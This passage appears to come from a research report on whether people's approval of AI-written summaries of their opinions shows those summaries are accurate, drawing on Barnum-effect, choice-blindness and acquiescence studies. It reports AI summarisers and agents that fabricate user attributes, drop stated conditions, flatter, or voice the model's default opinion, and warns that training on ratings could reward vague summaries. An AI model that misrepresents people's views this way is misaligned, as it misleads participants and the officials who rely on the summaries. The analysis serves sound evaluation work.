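| Moral Graph Elicitation (Klingefjord and colleagues) | A values card drafted by GPT-4, or a matching card already in the pool | Whether it accurately reflects what they value, answered in the chat; later a survey, 1–5 | Yes, by asking the chatbot | The chatbot discusses it, and may submit the card unchanged | 89.1% felt well represented by the process |
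| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | A statement for a group of about five | Whether they personally agree, seven points; also a ranking | No, but they can write a critique | One round of revision | 56% preferred it to a human mediator's; 64–68% preferred the revised version |
| Habermolt (Low and colleagues) | An opinion that an agent has already submitted for them | No question before use | Yes, at any time afterwards | The platform recalculates the group result | No rating to report |

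## What a rating of "this represents me" measures

A participant can honestly say that a text represents her even when it misreports her views. She may rate it highly because she agrees with its content, likes its prose, enjoyed the conversation before it, feels that somebody has finally listened to her, or doesn't mind if the city publishes it. An operator might want to know about any of these reasons, but someone who cites her rating as evidence of representation is assuming that she was judging how accurately the text reports her views.

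### Agreeing with a text

The resident can agree with a text about clean air that reports nothing she said. She might also disagree with a summary that repeats her complaint about the vans word for word, if she has calmed down since typing it.

The Habermas Machine's endorsement question measures personal agreement, which suits Tessler and colleagues' aim of finding statements that people with different opinions could jointly accept. But the answers can mislead anyone who wants to know what those people wrote. Suppose four members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 and the fifth doesn't. The fifth may disagree with a statement that describes this split accurately but sides with the four, while all five could agree with a paragraph about how much young people's voices matter, even though it reports nobody's position.

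The ratings may not measure agreement alone. Tessler and colleagues suggest that participants may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair deliberation, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. This is a bit like accepting the result of an election after your candidate has lost. It is a reasonable attitude to a group statement, but the average rating doesn't show how many participants took it.

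### Better prose than one's own

People rarely write well when typing to a chatbot. The resident might have written, "vans all day its a joke, shut it if you want but leave the bus." The chatbot could turn this into "Deliveries have taken over the street, and closing it would give it back to the people who live there." She may well wish she had written that, since it is better argued than anything she said. But the argument came from the model, and the summary omits her condition that the bus stay.

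Tessler and colleagues had participants rate the quality of each argument separately from their agreement with it. The odds of a higher quality rating were 1.54 times as great for the machine's statements as for those of human mediators, and the odds of a higher agreement rating were 1.36 times as great. Participants evidently distinguished between the two questions. The length of a statement also affected both ratings.

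Another of their questions comes closer to measuring representation. At the end of each round, participants said which text best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%. Some had changed their minds by then, which would explain part of this, but in 60.3% of rounds participants reported that their view had not changed. Since 66.6% and 60.3% add up to 126.9%, in at least 26.9% of rounds someone with an unchanged view thought the group statement expressed it better than their own words did.

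The AI may have put into words what these participants meant all along, or they may have preferred a fuller, smoother text to a paragraph they had written in five minutes. Telling these apart requires knowing whether they already held the reasons in the statement before they read it. A reason they would have given with more time is arguably part of their view, but one that merely sounds good to them is an addition.

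Good prose can raise people's opinion of the content as well as the writing. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had 69 people with a background in machine learning judge abstracts of papers in that field. Each paper had three abstracts: the original, one that a language model wrote from the full paper, and one that the model made by rewriting the original. Readers rated the rewritten abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness. The trust scale included the item "Based on the abstract, I trust the research." The model's only input for the rewrite was the title and original abstract, so the extra trust can only have come from its rewording.

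Readers gave the lowest ratings to the abstracts the model wrote from scratch, so this doesn't mean that they prefer whatever a model writes. The model was also a small one from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B. And these readers were judging other people's research, whereas the resident is judging an account of herself, a subject she knows much better. That knowledge should give her some protection, at least where the text is specific enough to be wrong.

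Models add things that people never told them. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), researchers built a benchmark in which language models received a few facts about each of 150 invented users and wrote personalised content. The researchers sorted the claims in it into grounded, reasonable, stereotyped and fabricated, and concluded that nearly half of what a personalised model "knows" about a user is something the user never communicated. Some of the tasks called for imagination, so a model that summarises an interview it has just conducted should do better. However, the models fabricated more when an attribute was less observable, and the reasons behind someone's opinion are hard to observe.

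### Enjoying the interview and feeling heard

After the interviews about meaning in life, Geiecke and Jaravel asked participants what they thought of the experience. For a similar interview in future, 43% would rather have an AI interviewer, 19% a human, and the rest didn't mind. Only 12% would have preferred to type their answers into text boxes. One participant explained, "they listened", and another felt able to be honest without being judged. Others had complaints, such as "the AI was too fast. It felt like an interrogation."

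An annoyed participant might mark down an accurate summary, and a contented one might accept a bad summary. Feeling heard is a little different from being satisfied with the process, because a person can find a conversation slow and repetitive and still feel taken seriously. Suppose the resident has written to the council about the bus for three years without a reply, and the chatbot is the first to ask her a follow-up question. She may give the summary a 7 out of gratitude, even though it leaves out the bus stop. She could be right that the chatbot listened well, since a system can ask good questions and then write a bad summary. In Moral Graph Elicitation, for example, a separate prompt drafts the values card.

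Some evidence suggests that enjoyment of the conversation isn't the main thing these ratings measure. Participants in Geiecke and Jaravel's study strongly preferred the interview to text boxes, but they rated its content only slightly higher than the text-box group rated their own answers. If the ratings had mostly measured enjoyment, the gap should have been wider.

### Permission

Member checks have long served partly to get people's consent, and an endorsement can amount to no more than that. The resident may approve the summary because it leaves out her mother, whose health she doesn't want her neighbours to read about. She might also reject a faithful summary. If she had typed that the councillor behind the plan only wants more customers for his own shop, she wouldn't want the city to publish that.

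Habermolt goes furthest in substituting permission for a judgement of accuracy, because it treats a user's silence as permission to keep using her agent's opinion.

Geiecke and Jaravel's careers interview and Moral Graph Elicitation ask participants about accuracy, which suits the purpose better than asking whether they agree. But psychologists have known since the 1940s that people also give high accuracy ratings to descriptions that weren't written about them.

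### The Barnum effect

The clinical psychologist Bertram Forer used the term "personal validation" for testing a description by asking the person described whether it is right. AI-written summaries are tested the same way when participants rate whether a summary represents them. A man who read character from handwriting in a night club once told Forer that his method must be scientific because his clients confirmed his readings, and Forer replied that a psychologist could do as well blindfolded.

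For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) had 39 students in his introductory psychology class fill in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, and secret hopes. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Forer had taken most of them from a news-stand astrology book. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so that nobody could read a neighbour's sketch.

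The students rated how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it a 5, 18 a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of about 4.3. They rated the questionnaire itself even higher as a test, with only one rating below 4. Forer then read out the first statement in the sketch and asked who had a similar one. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

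The students were more selective when they marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. All but one of the 39 accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", but only 12 accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic". Only two students marked all 13 statements as true, so at least 14 of the 16 who gave the sketch a perfect score had marked at least one statement as false or uncertain. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of single statements, and an AI mediator collects an overall rating when it asks for one number about a whole summary.

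Psychologists later called the tendency to accept such descriptions the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. Teachers still demonstrate it, and *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* presents classroom materials for doing so, on the grounds that people tend to find fake tests completely believable.

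In their review *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) argue that people accept many of these statements because the statements fit and they have nothing to compare them with, not because they are gullible. Forer's students were mostly right about themselves, but they wrongly credited the test with having found something out. If a statement is true of nearly everyone, the student it was meant for will say "yes" to it, but so would most other students.

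Of the results in the review, Harris and Greene's creates the most difficulty for comparing summaries by their ratings. They gave students a Barnum description, feedback from their actual results on a personality inventory, or feedback with those results reversed. Students rated the Barnum description as more accurate than the genuine feedback but less individual, so they could tell, when asked, that it would fit other people. An operator who asked only about accuracy would have picked the vague text.

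Dickson and Kelly also describe how clients' praise can encourage clinicians to give more vague and general interpretations, which clients sometimes praise more than specific and accurate ones. A developer who trains a language model on participants' ratings risks encouraging vague summaries in the same way, but faster.

### Flattery and machine-made descriptions

People also accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) tested whether this holds when they believe the description comes from an AI. The 238 participants answered questionnaires about astrology and personality, then played ten rounds of an investment game with virtual money. Each then read three predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. Lee had fixed the predictions in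 advance. A random half of the participants read that they were rational investors who could expect higher returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and could expect lower ones.

On a 7-point scale, the favourable predictions averaged 5.18 for how personalised they seemed, against 3.70 for the unfavourable ones. For validity, the averages were 4.89 and 3.70. In Lee's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, favourable AI predictions were rated 42% higher for personalisation and 36% higher for validity. Participants found the AI's predictions more valid than those from astrology and about as valid as those from personality psychology.

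Neither kind of prediction was based on how anyone had played, so the difference can't reflect better analysis. But it may partly reflect accuracy. Dickson and Kelly mention the objection that changing how favourable a description is also changes how many people it fits, and perhaps more of Lee's participants were sensible investors than impulsive ones. The resident's summary had the same advantage, since few people would object to being told that they value clean air and safety.

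Lee's predictions were only presented as coming from an AI, but *Divination by Prompt* (2026) covers readings that a model actually wrote, for people on Chinese social media who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. Among those who took a clear position on whether this works, a substantial portion called the readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The study attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and remember whatever supports a belief. For example, a user remembers that the model seemed to know about a change of school in childhood and forgets what it got wrong. People with a striking story are also more likely to post it, so these reports can't show how often users in general find the readings accurate.

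A summary of an interview should be easier to judge than a horoscope, because it is about a particular street and the resident can compare it with her own words, which are still on the screen. Dickson and Kelly note that people can often easily tell true feedback from false when it is specific, and most people would reject a statement that they have one brown eye and one grey. How much the Barnum effect matters for AI summaries therefore depends on how specific the summaries are.

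### When model-written opinions resemble one another

Habermolt provides some evidence on this, because its agents write opinions for many different people on the same question. Low and colleagues measured how similar these opinions were using cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Scores depend on the program used, so the comparison between groups matters more than any single score.

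When agents on the platform wrote opinions from their notes, without involving the user at the time, the average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745. When the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic, it was 0.649. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Almost all the agents in that deliberation had substantial notes on their users.

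The similarity among the agents' opinions doesn't seem to come from the style of a particular model or from a lack of information about users. Some users run their own agents outside the platform, presumably with a wider range of models, and those agents' opinions were just as similar to one another, at 0.747. Opinions written from longer notes were no more distinctive and, if anything, were slightly more similar to the rest (a rank correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship). Low and colleagues think the agents may be expressing the model's default opinion on a topic instead of one based on their notes about the user.

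That is plausible, but opinions can be similar and still be faithful. People who sign up for a platform like this may well agree with one another about AI safety. Opinions that open the same way may also be repeating the question, then differ in the sentences that follow. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't fully explain a gap of this kind, but people who choose to be interviewed on a topic may have more unusual views about it than those who leave it to an agent.

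Habermolt's users didn't rate these opinions, so nobody knows how many they would have endorsed. But if the opinions in a deliberation are nearly interchangeable, a user who accepts her own would probably have accepted another user's too. Her "yes" would then be evidence that the text was acceptable to people like her, but little evidence that the agent had understood her.

### How much an endorsement is worth

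The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an endorsement indicates that a text is faithful. It is the endorsement rate for faithful texts divided by the rate for unfaithful ones. The odds that an endorsed text is faithful equal the odds before the rating multiplied by this ratio. With a ratio of 4.75, for example, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 19 to 1 (95%).

The table applies this to three cases with invented figures. In all three, readers endorse 95% of faithful summaries. Lenient readers endorse 78% of unfaithful ones, for a ratio of about 1.2, while critical readers endorse 20%, for a ratio of 4.75. The third case has equally critical readers but better summaries.

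| Per 1,000 summaries | Lenient readers | Critical readers | Critical readers, better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries | 800 | 800 | 955 |
| Faithful summaries endorsed | 760 | 760 | 907 |
| Unfaithful summaries endorsed | 156 | 40 | 9 |
| Overall endorsement rate | 92% | 80% | 92% |
| Chance that an endorsed summary is faithful | 83% | 95% | 99% |

A rate of 92% could come from lenient readers of a system that gets one summary in five wrong, or from critical readers of a system that gets fewer than one in twenty wrong. Lenient readers also produce a higher rate than critical readers for the same summaries, so a consultation that reports 80% may have better reason to trust the texts its participants endorsed than one that reports 92%.

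An objection from a lenient reader is also weaker evidence that a summary is unfaithful. Lenient readers object to 84 summaries, of which 40 are faithful. If an operator rewrote every summary that drew an objection, nearly half of the rewrites would be unnecessary, and 156 unfaithful summaries would remain in use. Critical readers object to 200 summaries, and 160 of those are unfaithful.

Agreement, good prose and a pleasant interview weaken the evidence in much the same way, by adding endorsements that don't depend on whether the summary is faithful. Suppose that, in the example with 800 faithful summaries, half of the critical readers now say yes simply because they enjoyed the conversation. Endorsement rises from 95% to 97.5% for faithful summaries and from 20% to 60% for unfaithful ones, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to about 1.6. The operator sees the overall endorsement rate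 rise from 80% to 90%, while the chance that an endorsed summary is faithful drops from 95% to 87%.

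## Whether people notice that a summary misstates their view

The critical readers in these invented examples object to four out of five unfaithful summaries, which they can do only if they notice what is wrong. Psychologists have tested how well people notice such changes by recording a person's answer, secretly replacing it with a different one, and asking the person to explain it. Many people don't notice the replacement, which psychologists call choice blindness, and some go on to defend the new answer.

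In the first experiment, published in 2005, participants pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. They missed 308 of 354 swaps (87%), according to *This is the person you selected* (2014). When the researchers asked participants, before revealing the trick, whether they would notice if someone swapped their choice, almost all said yes (Strandberg, *The malleability of political attitudes*, 2020). A participant's confidence that she would notice a bad summary is therefore weak evidence that she would.

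People have no particular reason to remember a stranger's face, and they may hardly care which of two faces they picked. Later experiments tested opinions instead.

### Reversed moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

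The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements onto the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted.

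After rating the statements, participants read three of them aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explained their ratings. To make sure they understood, the experimenter restated each position as a question, beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that". Participants still caught only 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at the time. Counting reversals that participants said afterwards had felt wrong raises these figures to 44% and 50%. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of their two reversals. Those who caught one generally blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

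To test whether participants who missed a reversal had taken up the new position or only gone along with it, the researchers gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who didn't know the original answers. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

### A false political profile

A year later, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, came closer to testing a summary by giving people a false overall account of their politics. They ran the study in Malmö and Lund, Sweden, late in the 2010 general election campaign, and included only people who still intended to vote.

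Participants first marked on a 100-millimetre line how certain they were to vote for the left-wing or the right-wing coalition. They then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, for example that petrol taxes should go up or that private companies should be allowed to run major hospitals. A control group of 47 explained some of their real answers. The experimenter watched the other 113 fill in the form and secretly completed a second copy that favoured the opposite coalition. The back of this copy was sticky, so when the experimenter laid a notebook over the participant's form, the false answers stuck on top of the real ones.

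On average, the experimenter altered 6.8 of the 12 answers, moving each by about 36 millimetres and across the midpoint. Participants had to explain about four of the altered answers. They corrected 22% of those, and 47% of participants corrected none. Participants again attributed the errors to misreading or marking the wrong end, and only one suspected that anyone had tampered with her form.

The experimenter then placed a coloured transparent sheet over the form and, together with the participant, counted the answers that favoured each coalition. The count included corrections, but only 8% of participants had corrected enough answers to get a score on their own side. The other 92% got a score favouring the coalition opposed to the one they had said they would vote for or, if they had been undecided, opposed to the one their real answers favoured. All of them accepted the score as their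 own, and many then moved their voting intention towards the coalition it favoured.

The 92% is less surprising than it looks. By the time participants saw the score, most of them had already accepted the answers it came from, and they had watched the experimenter count. Hall and colleagues say that endorsement follows logically from this, unless someone suspects a trick. The score also did not contradict the voting intention that participants had marked minutes earlier, since a person can agree with one side on taxes and hospitals and still vote for the other because she trusts its leaders. But participants could have gone back to check the individual answers when they saw an unexpected total. They were still free to correct them, and hardly anyone corrected enough of them to bring the score back.

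The 22% may be the more useful figure for summaries, and if anything it is too high, because it covers only the answers that the experimenter asked participants to justify. Nearly three other altered answers per person went into the score without any discussion. An AI mediator that asks for one rating of a whole summary doesn't point the reader to any particular claim in it.

If people accept false profiles 92% of the time, their acceptance is almost no evidence that a profile is accurate. Even if they accepted every accurate profile, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1. However, when the Swedish voters looked back at their answers, they saw the false ones in place of their own, whereas the resident can still see her own words.

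### Swapped preferences between AI responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested online whether people notice when a choice they made is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one, as people do when developers collect preferences for training language models. For half of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a new page that showed only one reply, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For four of these ten pairs, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

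Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One of them had chosen a reply explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

That participant was not typical. Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly described the substituted reply. Another 69 described the person's original choice, and 71 were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). People who explained their original choice may not have read the substituted reply closely, or they may have noticed the swap and carried on. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. In the final questionnaire, nine people described what had happened even though they had not objected to any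 of the swaps.

Wu argues that it doesn't matter to someone training a model on these choices whether people missed a swap or noticed it and said nothing, because the data are the same either way. The same is true for an operator who collects ratings of summaries. The difference does matter to anyone trying to improve the check, because a clearer way to object might help people who noticed the error but won't help those who didn't.

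The 9% is probably too low to apply to the resident. Participants agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56% of the time, which suggests that many choices were close to random. The replies also had nothing to do with the participants' own lives, and participants were asked for a justification but not whether the displayed reply was the right one.

### Witnesses checking their own statements

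A witness who reviews a statement before it goes to court has a task more like the resident's, and courts have practical reasons to care whether witnesses notice changes. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* mentions official findings that British police deliberately altered 164 testimonies about the 1989 Hillsborough football stadium disaster. The psychologist Kevin Cochran and his co-authors proposed the term "memory blindness" for cases in which people miss a change to their own account of an event and then remember the false version.

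Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and had them mark on a 96-millimetre line how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. The researchers altered three of each person's answers and discussed them with that person straight away. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, far more than the Swedish voters did. They were more likely to correct large alterations. The ones they corrected averaged 60 millimetres, and the ones they missed averaged 49. The election study found no such difference, but its alterations were smaller on average.

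Only 17% of the corrections matched the original mark exactly, and 64% were slightly closer to the false answer than that mark was. People remember the position of a mark on a line imprecisely, so some drift is natural, but random error alone would have been about as likely to move the corrections away from the false answer.

When a statement was ambiguous, participants sometimes interpreted it to fit their altered answer. One statement said that the older kidnapper jumped into the car and drove away. A participant who had disagreed with this found her mark moved to the middle, and explained, "I just mean that he jumps in, but he's not the one driving." Similarly, if the resident reads in her summary that she "hopes public transport will stay accessible", she may think this refers to her bus stop and see nothing wrong with it.

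Participants in these experiments had only marked a line. In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017), participants watched a film of an attempted assault at a bus stop, typed a statement about it in their own words, saved the file and printed it. The experimenter then secretly changed up to four details in the file. For instance, if a participant had written that the attacker pushed the woman into the bus stop, the experimenter changed this to pushing her to the ground. Participants later reread the statement and answered questions about it, some of which assumed the false details.

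When this happened within half an hour, participants caught 74% of the changes during the interview. Another group caught 75% after two days, and a third caught only 37% after a month. Participants picked out further changes in a questionnaire at the end, which raised the totals to 89%, 88% and 54%. They had originally got at least 97% of the altered details right, so a failure to take in the scene doesn't explain why they missed changes. They also rarely raised false alarms, wrongly suspecting only 23 unaltered details across all three experiments.

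Forgetting evidently makes changes harder to catch, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* points out that people also miss swaps minutes after making a choice. An AI mediator that shows its summary at once avoids the month's delay, but Habermolt's weekly emails may not, because they ask users to review what an agent wrote from notes of an earlier interview.

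Sagana and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which someone else wrote up what witnesses said. In one, by Christianson and colleagues, an experimenter made six changes while transcribing people's accounts of a mock crime, then told them to look for mistakes. People who read the transcript aloud caught 72% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it caught 15%. In the other, by van Bergen and colleagues, participants caught 55% of the false details after a day and 27.5% after two weeks.

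| Study | What the researchers changed | Changes caught at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, moral survey | The statement beside the person's rating, to its opposite | 34% of principles, 49% of issues |
| Hall and colleagues, election survey | The rating, to the other side of the midpoint | 22% of those discussed |
| Wu | The preferred chatbot reply, to the rejected one | 9% |
| Stille and colleagues | The rating of a statement about a film | 61% |
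| Sagana and colleagues | Details in the person's own typed statement | 74–75% within two days, 37% after a month |
| Christianson and colleagues | Details in a transcript, with instructions to find mistakes | 72% when reading, 15% when listening |

### Reasons to expect better from the resident

These detection rates differ so much that the details of the task clearly matter, and in several respects the resident has an easier one.

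A participant who checks an AI-written summary of her view knows that a machine wrote it. Participants in the paper surveys had little reason to suspect a forgery, because the marks looked like their own and the form had apparently never left their sight. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that insisting on the original choice after a good magic trick would mean "questioning the workings of the physical world". Wu found that people can miss swaps without any sleight of hand, but his participants still saw the reply under a heading that attributed it to them.

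Participants in the transcript experiment had little reason for this trust, because they knew that someone else had typed up their words and had been told to look for mistakes. Those who read the text did much better than the Swedish voters, but still missed more than a quarter of the changes. Those who listened to it did far worse than the readers, which is a concern for voice interviewers that speak their summaries aloud. Telling people to expect errors may not explain why the readers did better than the voters. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018), warnings about possible mistakes helped witnesses detect swapped suspects sooner but not more often.

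The resident also gave reasons in her own words, and changes to these should be easier for her to notice than a change to a mark on a scale. A person who marked 70 out of 100 an hour ago has little to help them remember the number. The high detection rates for typed statements support this. But those statements were about events in a film, where there is a right answer, and the interviewer asked about each altered detail in turn. The rest of the text was also still in the witness's own words. An AI summary rewords everything, so the resident can't treat an unfamiliar phrase as a sign that the meaning has changed. She has to work out whether each new sentence means the same as what she typed.

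In the moral survey, participants caught more reversals of extreme ratings than of moderate ones, but they still missed 31% of reversals at the ends of the scale. Reversing an extreme rating also changes it more (9 becomes 1, while 6 becomes 4), so participants may have been responding to the size of the change rather than the strength of their opinion. In the election study, people who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more answers than other participants.

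People seem more likely to notice changes to their answers when the answers are about their own lives. Stille and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered people's answers about rules they had broken in the past, and participants missed only about 10% of the alterations. They add that the experimenter had left the room with the forms for ten minutes, which may have made people suspicious. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such difference in younger people. Still, the resident should find it easier to spot a false statement about her mother's health than one about her attitude to clean air, which she may never have thought about.

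### Whether silence means blindness

The most serious challenge to this research is that people may notice the swaps and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues tested this in two computer experiments. In one, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the other, 23 people chose between black-and-white pictures of faces. Eight times, each participant was shown a picture they had rejected and had to explain choosing it. Participants objected to 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps. The researchers then told them about the swaps, showed them all the pairs and asked them to pick out the swapped ones.

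Participants later identified 115 of the 138 photograph swaps they had not objected to, and 20 of the 68 face swaps. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened more for swapped pictures than for real choices, whether or not they objected. Ten people never objected to a photograph swap, and nine of them said they had thought it was part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen although they knew they hadn't chosen it. This weakens a striking argument for choice blindness, because people who fluently defend a false answer may not believe it.

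Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps across both experiments, but only 29% of those involving faces. Participants wrongly picked out about 9% of the unswapped pairs, so some of their correct identifications were probably guesses. They may also have worked out some answers afterwards, by looking at a pair and seeing which picture they liked better.

In their moral survey, Hall and colleagues anticipated the objection that participants might notice a change but not say so. They told participants that there was no hurry and that nobody would judge their opinions, and participants could easily admit to having misread a question. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions, then demonstrated the trick and asked whether participants had suspected anything like it. Embarrassed participants would have had a strong reason to say yes,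 but few did, and many seemed astonished. In the picture experiments, by contrast, everyone who answered this question claimed to have noticed.

This suggests that most people in the moral survey did not notice the reversals they let pass, while many in the picture experiments noticed but said nothing in order to be cooperative. Grassi and colleagues see no reason why silent detection should occur only on computers, and some people in the park probably kept quiet about reversals they noticed too, but nobody measured pupils there. A summary check at least removes the most common reason for silence, which is thinking that the error is part of the procedure. The resident is unlikely to think this when the form asks her whether the summary is accurate, though she may have other reasons for not correcting it.

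### Reversals, additions, shifts of emphasis and omissions

None of these researchers put errors into an AI-written summary of someone's opinions, so we can't infer from their detection rates how often the resident would catch one. They also mostly studied reversals, which give a person the opposite of her view, such as telling the resident that she opposes a car-free street. A competent language model should seldom make that kind of error. The errors in her real summary were subtler. It added clean air, changed the emphasis on the bus stop and left out her mother.

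People missed half or more of the reversals in the moral survey, and more in the election study, even though reversals should be the easiest of these errors to catch because the text contradicts something the reader has just said. These results give little reason to think that people catch most of the subtler errors, although a reader who can compare the summary with her own messages should do better than participants who could no longer see their original answers.

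An addition attributes something to a person that she never expressed. The best evidence comes from van Bergen and colleagues, whose participants accepted new details in their statements as well as altered ones. The rates of 55% and 27.5% seem to cover both kinds of change, so they don't show which is harder to spot. A witness can check a detail added to her account of an event by asking herself whether she saw it, but an opinion added to a summary may be one the person holds. If a summary adds that a resident values clean air, she probably does, so to catch the error she has to ask herself whether she said so.

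A shift of emphasis keeps the subject but changes how much it matters or how firmly the person holds to it. The results of Stille and colleagues suggest that people catch small changes less often than large ones, but even their smallest alteration covered a third of the line. Nobody tested a change as slight as turning "only if" into "hopefully". The typed witness statements offer weak evidence that people often miss subtler changes. Within two days, participants caught 88% of changes to what the attacker did, but only 52–56% of changes that gave the victim a normal figure instead of a fuller one. The evidence is weak because actions are also easier to remember than appearances, and each rate comes from a single detail.

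Omissions are the least studied kind of misstatement. In all of these experiments, participants could see the false material on the page. To find an omission, a reader has to remember what she said and check whether the summary includes it. Because any summary has to leave things out, a gap doesn't look like a mistake. Sagana and colleagues note that police sometimes omit details from witnesses' statements, but tested only alterations.

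People can also notice one error in a summary and miss others. In the published conversation from Moral Graph Elicitation, the participant kept asking for her values card to apply only to Christians but never objected to the card's other additions or omissions.

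## Endorsement given out of agreeableness or fatigue

The resident may see that the summary has turned her condition about the bus into a hope, and still give it a 6, because objecting takes effort and can feel rude. Survey researchers have long studied two habits that lead people to agree in this way. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement, or answer "yes" to a question, whatever it says. Satisficing is giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the right one.

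People acquiesce for several reasons. They often treat a survey as a conversation and want to be agreeable, as Wessman (2023) explains in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*. They may also see the question writer as an authority and avoid contradicting them, a possibility that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions. Or they may be satisficing, agreeing with a question they haven't thought about. Satisficing doesn't always produce a yes, though. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024) describes it more broadly as choosing answers that merely satisfy the survey's requirements, and on some questions that could mean ticking the middle of the scale every time.

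Agreeableness and fatigue both usually lead participants to approve a summary, because approving it ends the check and objecting tends to prolong it. But they call for different remedies. If a city made objecting easier, a resident who had read the summary and approved it out of politeness might object, but one who hadn't read it still wouldn't know whether there was anything to object to.

### Reversing the statement

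To measure acquiescence, researchers can give a random half of their sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If nobody acquiesced, the share who accept the statement would equal the share who reject its opposite. People who answer "true" to anything create a gap between these shares by raising the first and lowering the second.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, did this in August 2025 with true and false claims about American election campaigns, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and its negation. The gap averaged 11.7 percentage points among 2,193 people on the survey platform Lucid, close to the 14.7 points on the same platform in 2020. It was 4.9 points among 3,036 people from Bovitz, a panel with better response quality.

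Acquiescence adds agreement to both versions, so the gap counts it twice. If it adds the same amount to each, it raised agreement with each version by about 6 points on Lucid and 2.5 on Bovitz. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* cites an older estimate by the psychologist Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10%.

These participants were judging claims about public events, many of which they could only guess at, whereas the resident knows what she typed. Knowledge does seem to reduce acquiescence. On the Bovitz panel, the wording made no significant difference for a notorious story about people eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. But on Lucid, it made a difference of nearly 25 points among people who said they had postgraduate degrees. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and someone who isn't reading will acquiesce to a summary of her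 own views as easily as to a claim about public events.

Older research found more acquiescence among people with less education, but Cruz and colleagues found no relationship with education on the better panel. If the older finding held for summaries, the people least likely to object would also be the ones whose views the operator most needs to get right, since they have fewer other ways to be heard.

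A Swedish experiment found even less acquiescence. Wessman asked members of a volunteer panel about ten political proposals and included two of them twice, in opposite versions on separate screens. Of nearly 1,400 people who answered on an agree/disagree scale, only one agreed completely with both shrinking and enlarging the public sector, and eight agreed completely with investing both more and less in multiculturalism. However, these counts include only people who gave the most extreme answer both times, so they would miss a mildly agreeable person who picked "partially agree" for both versions.

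### Offering alternatives

Researchers can also replace an agree/disagree item with a choice between alternatives. The city could ask the resident whether she supports a car-free street unconditionally, only if the bus stop stays, or not at all. She would then have no statement to say yes to. Such questions also seem to make people think harder, according to eye-tracking research that Wessman cites.

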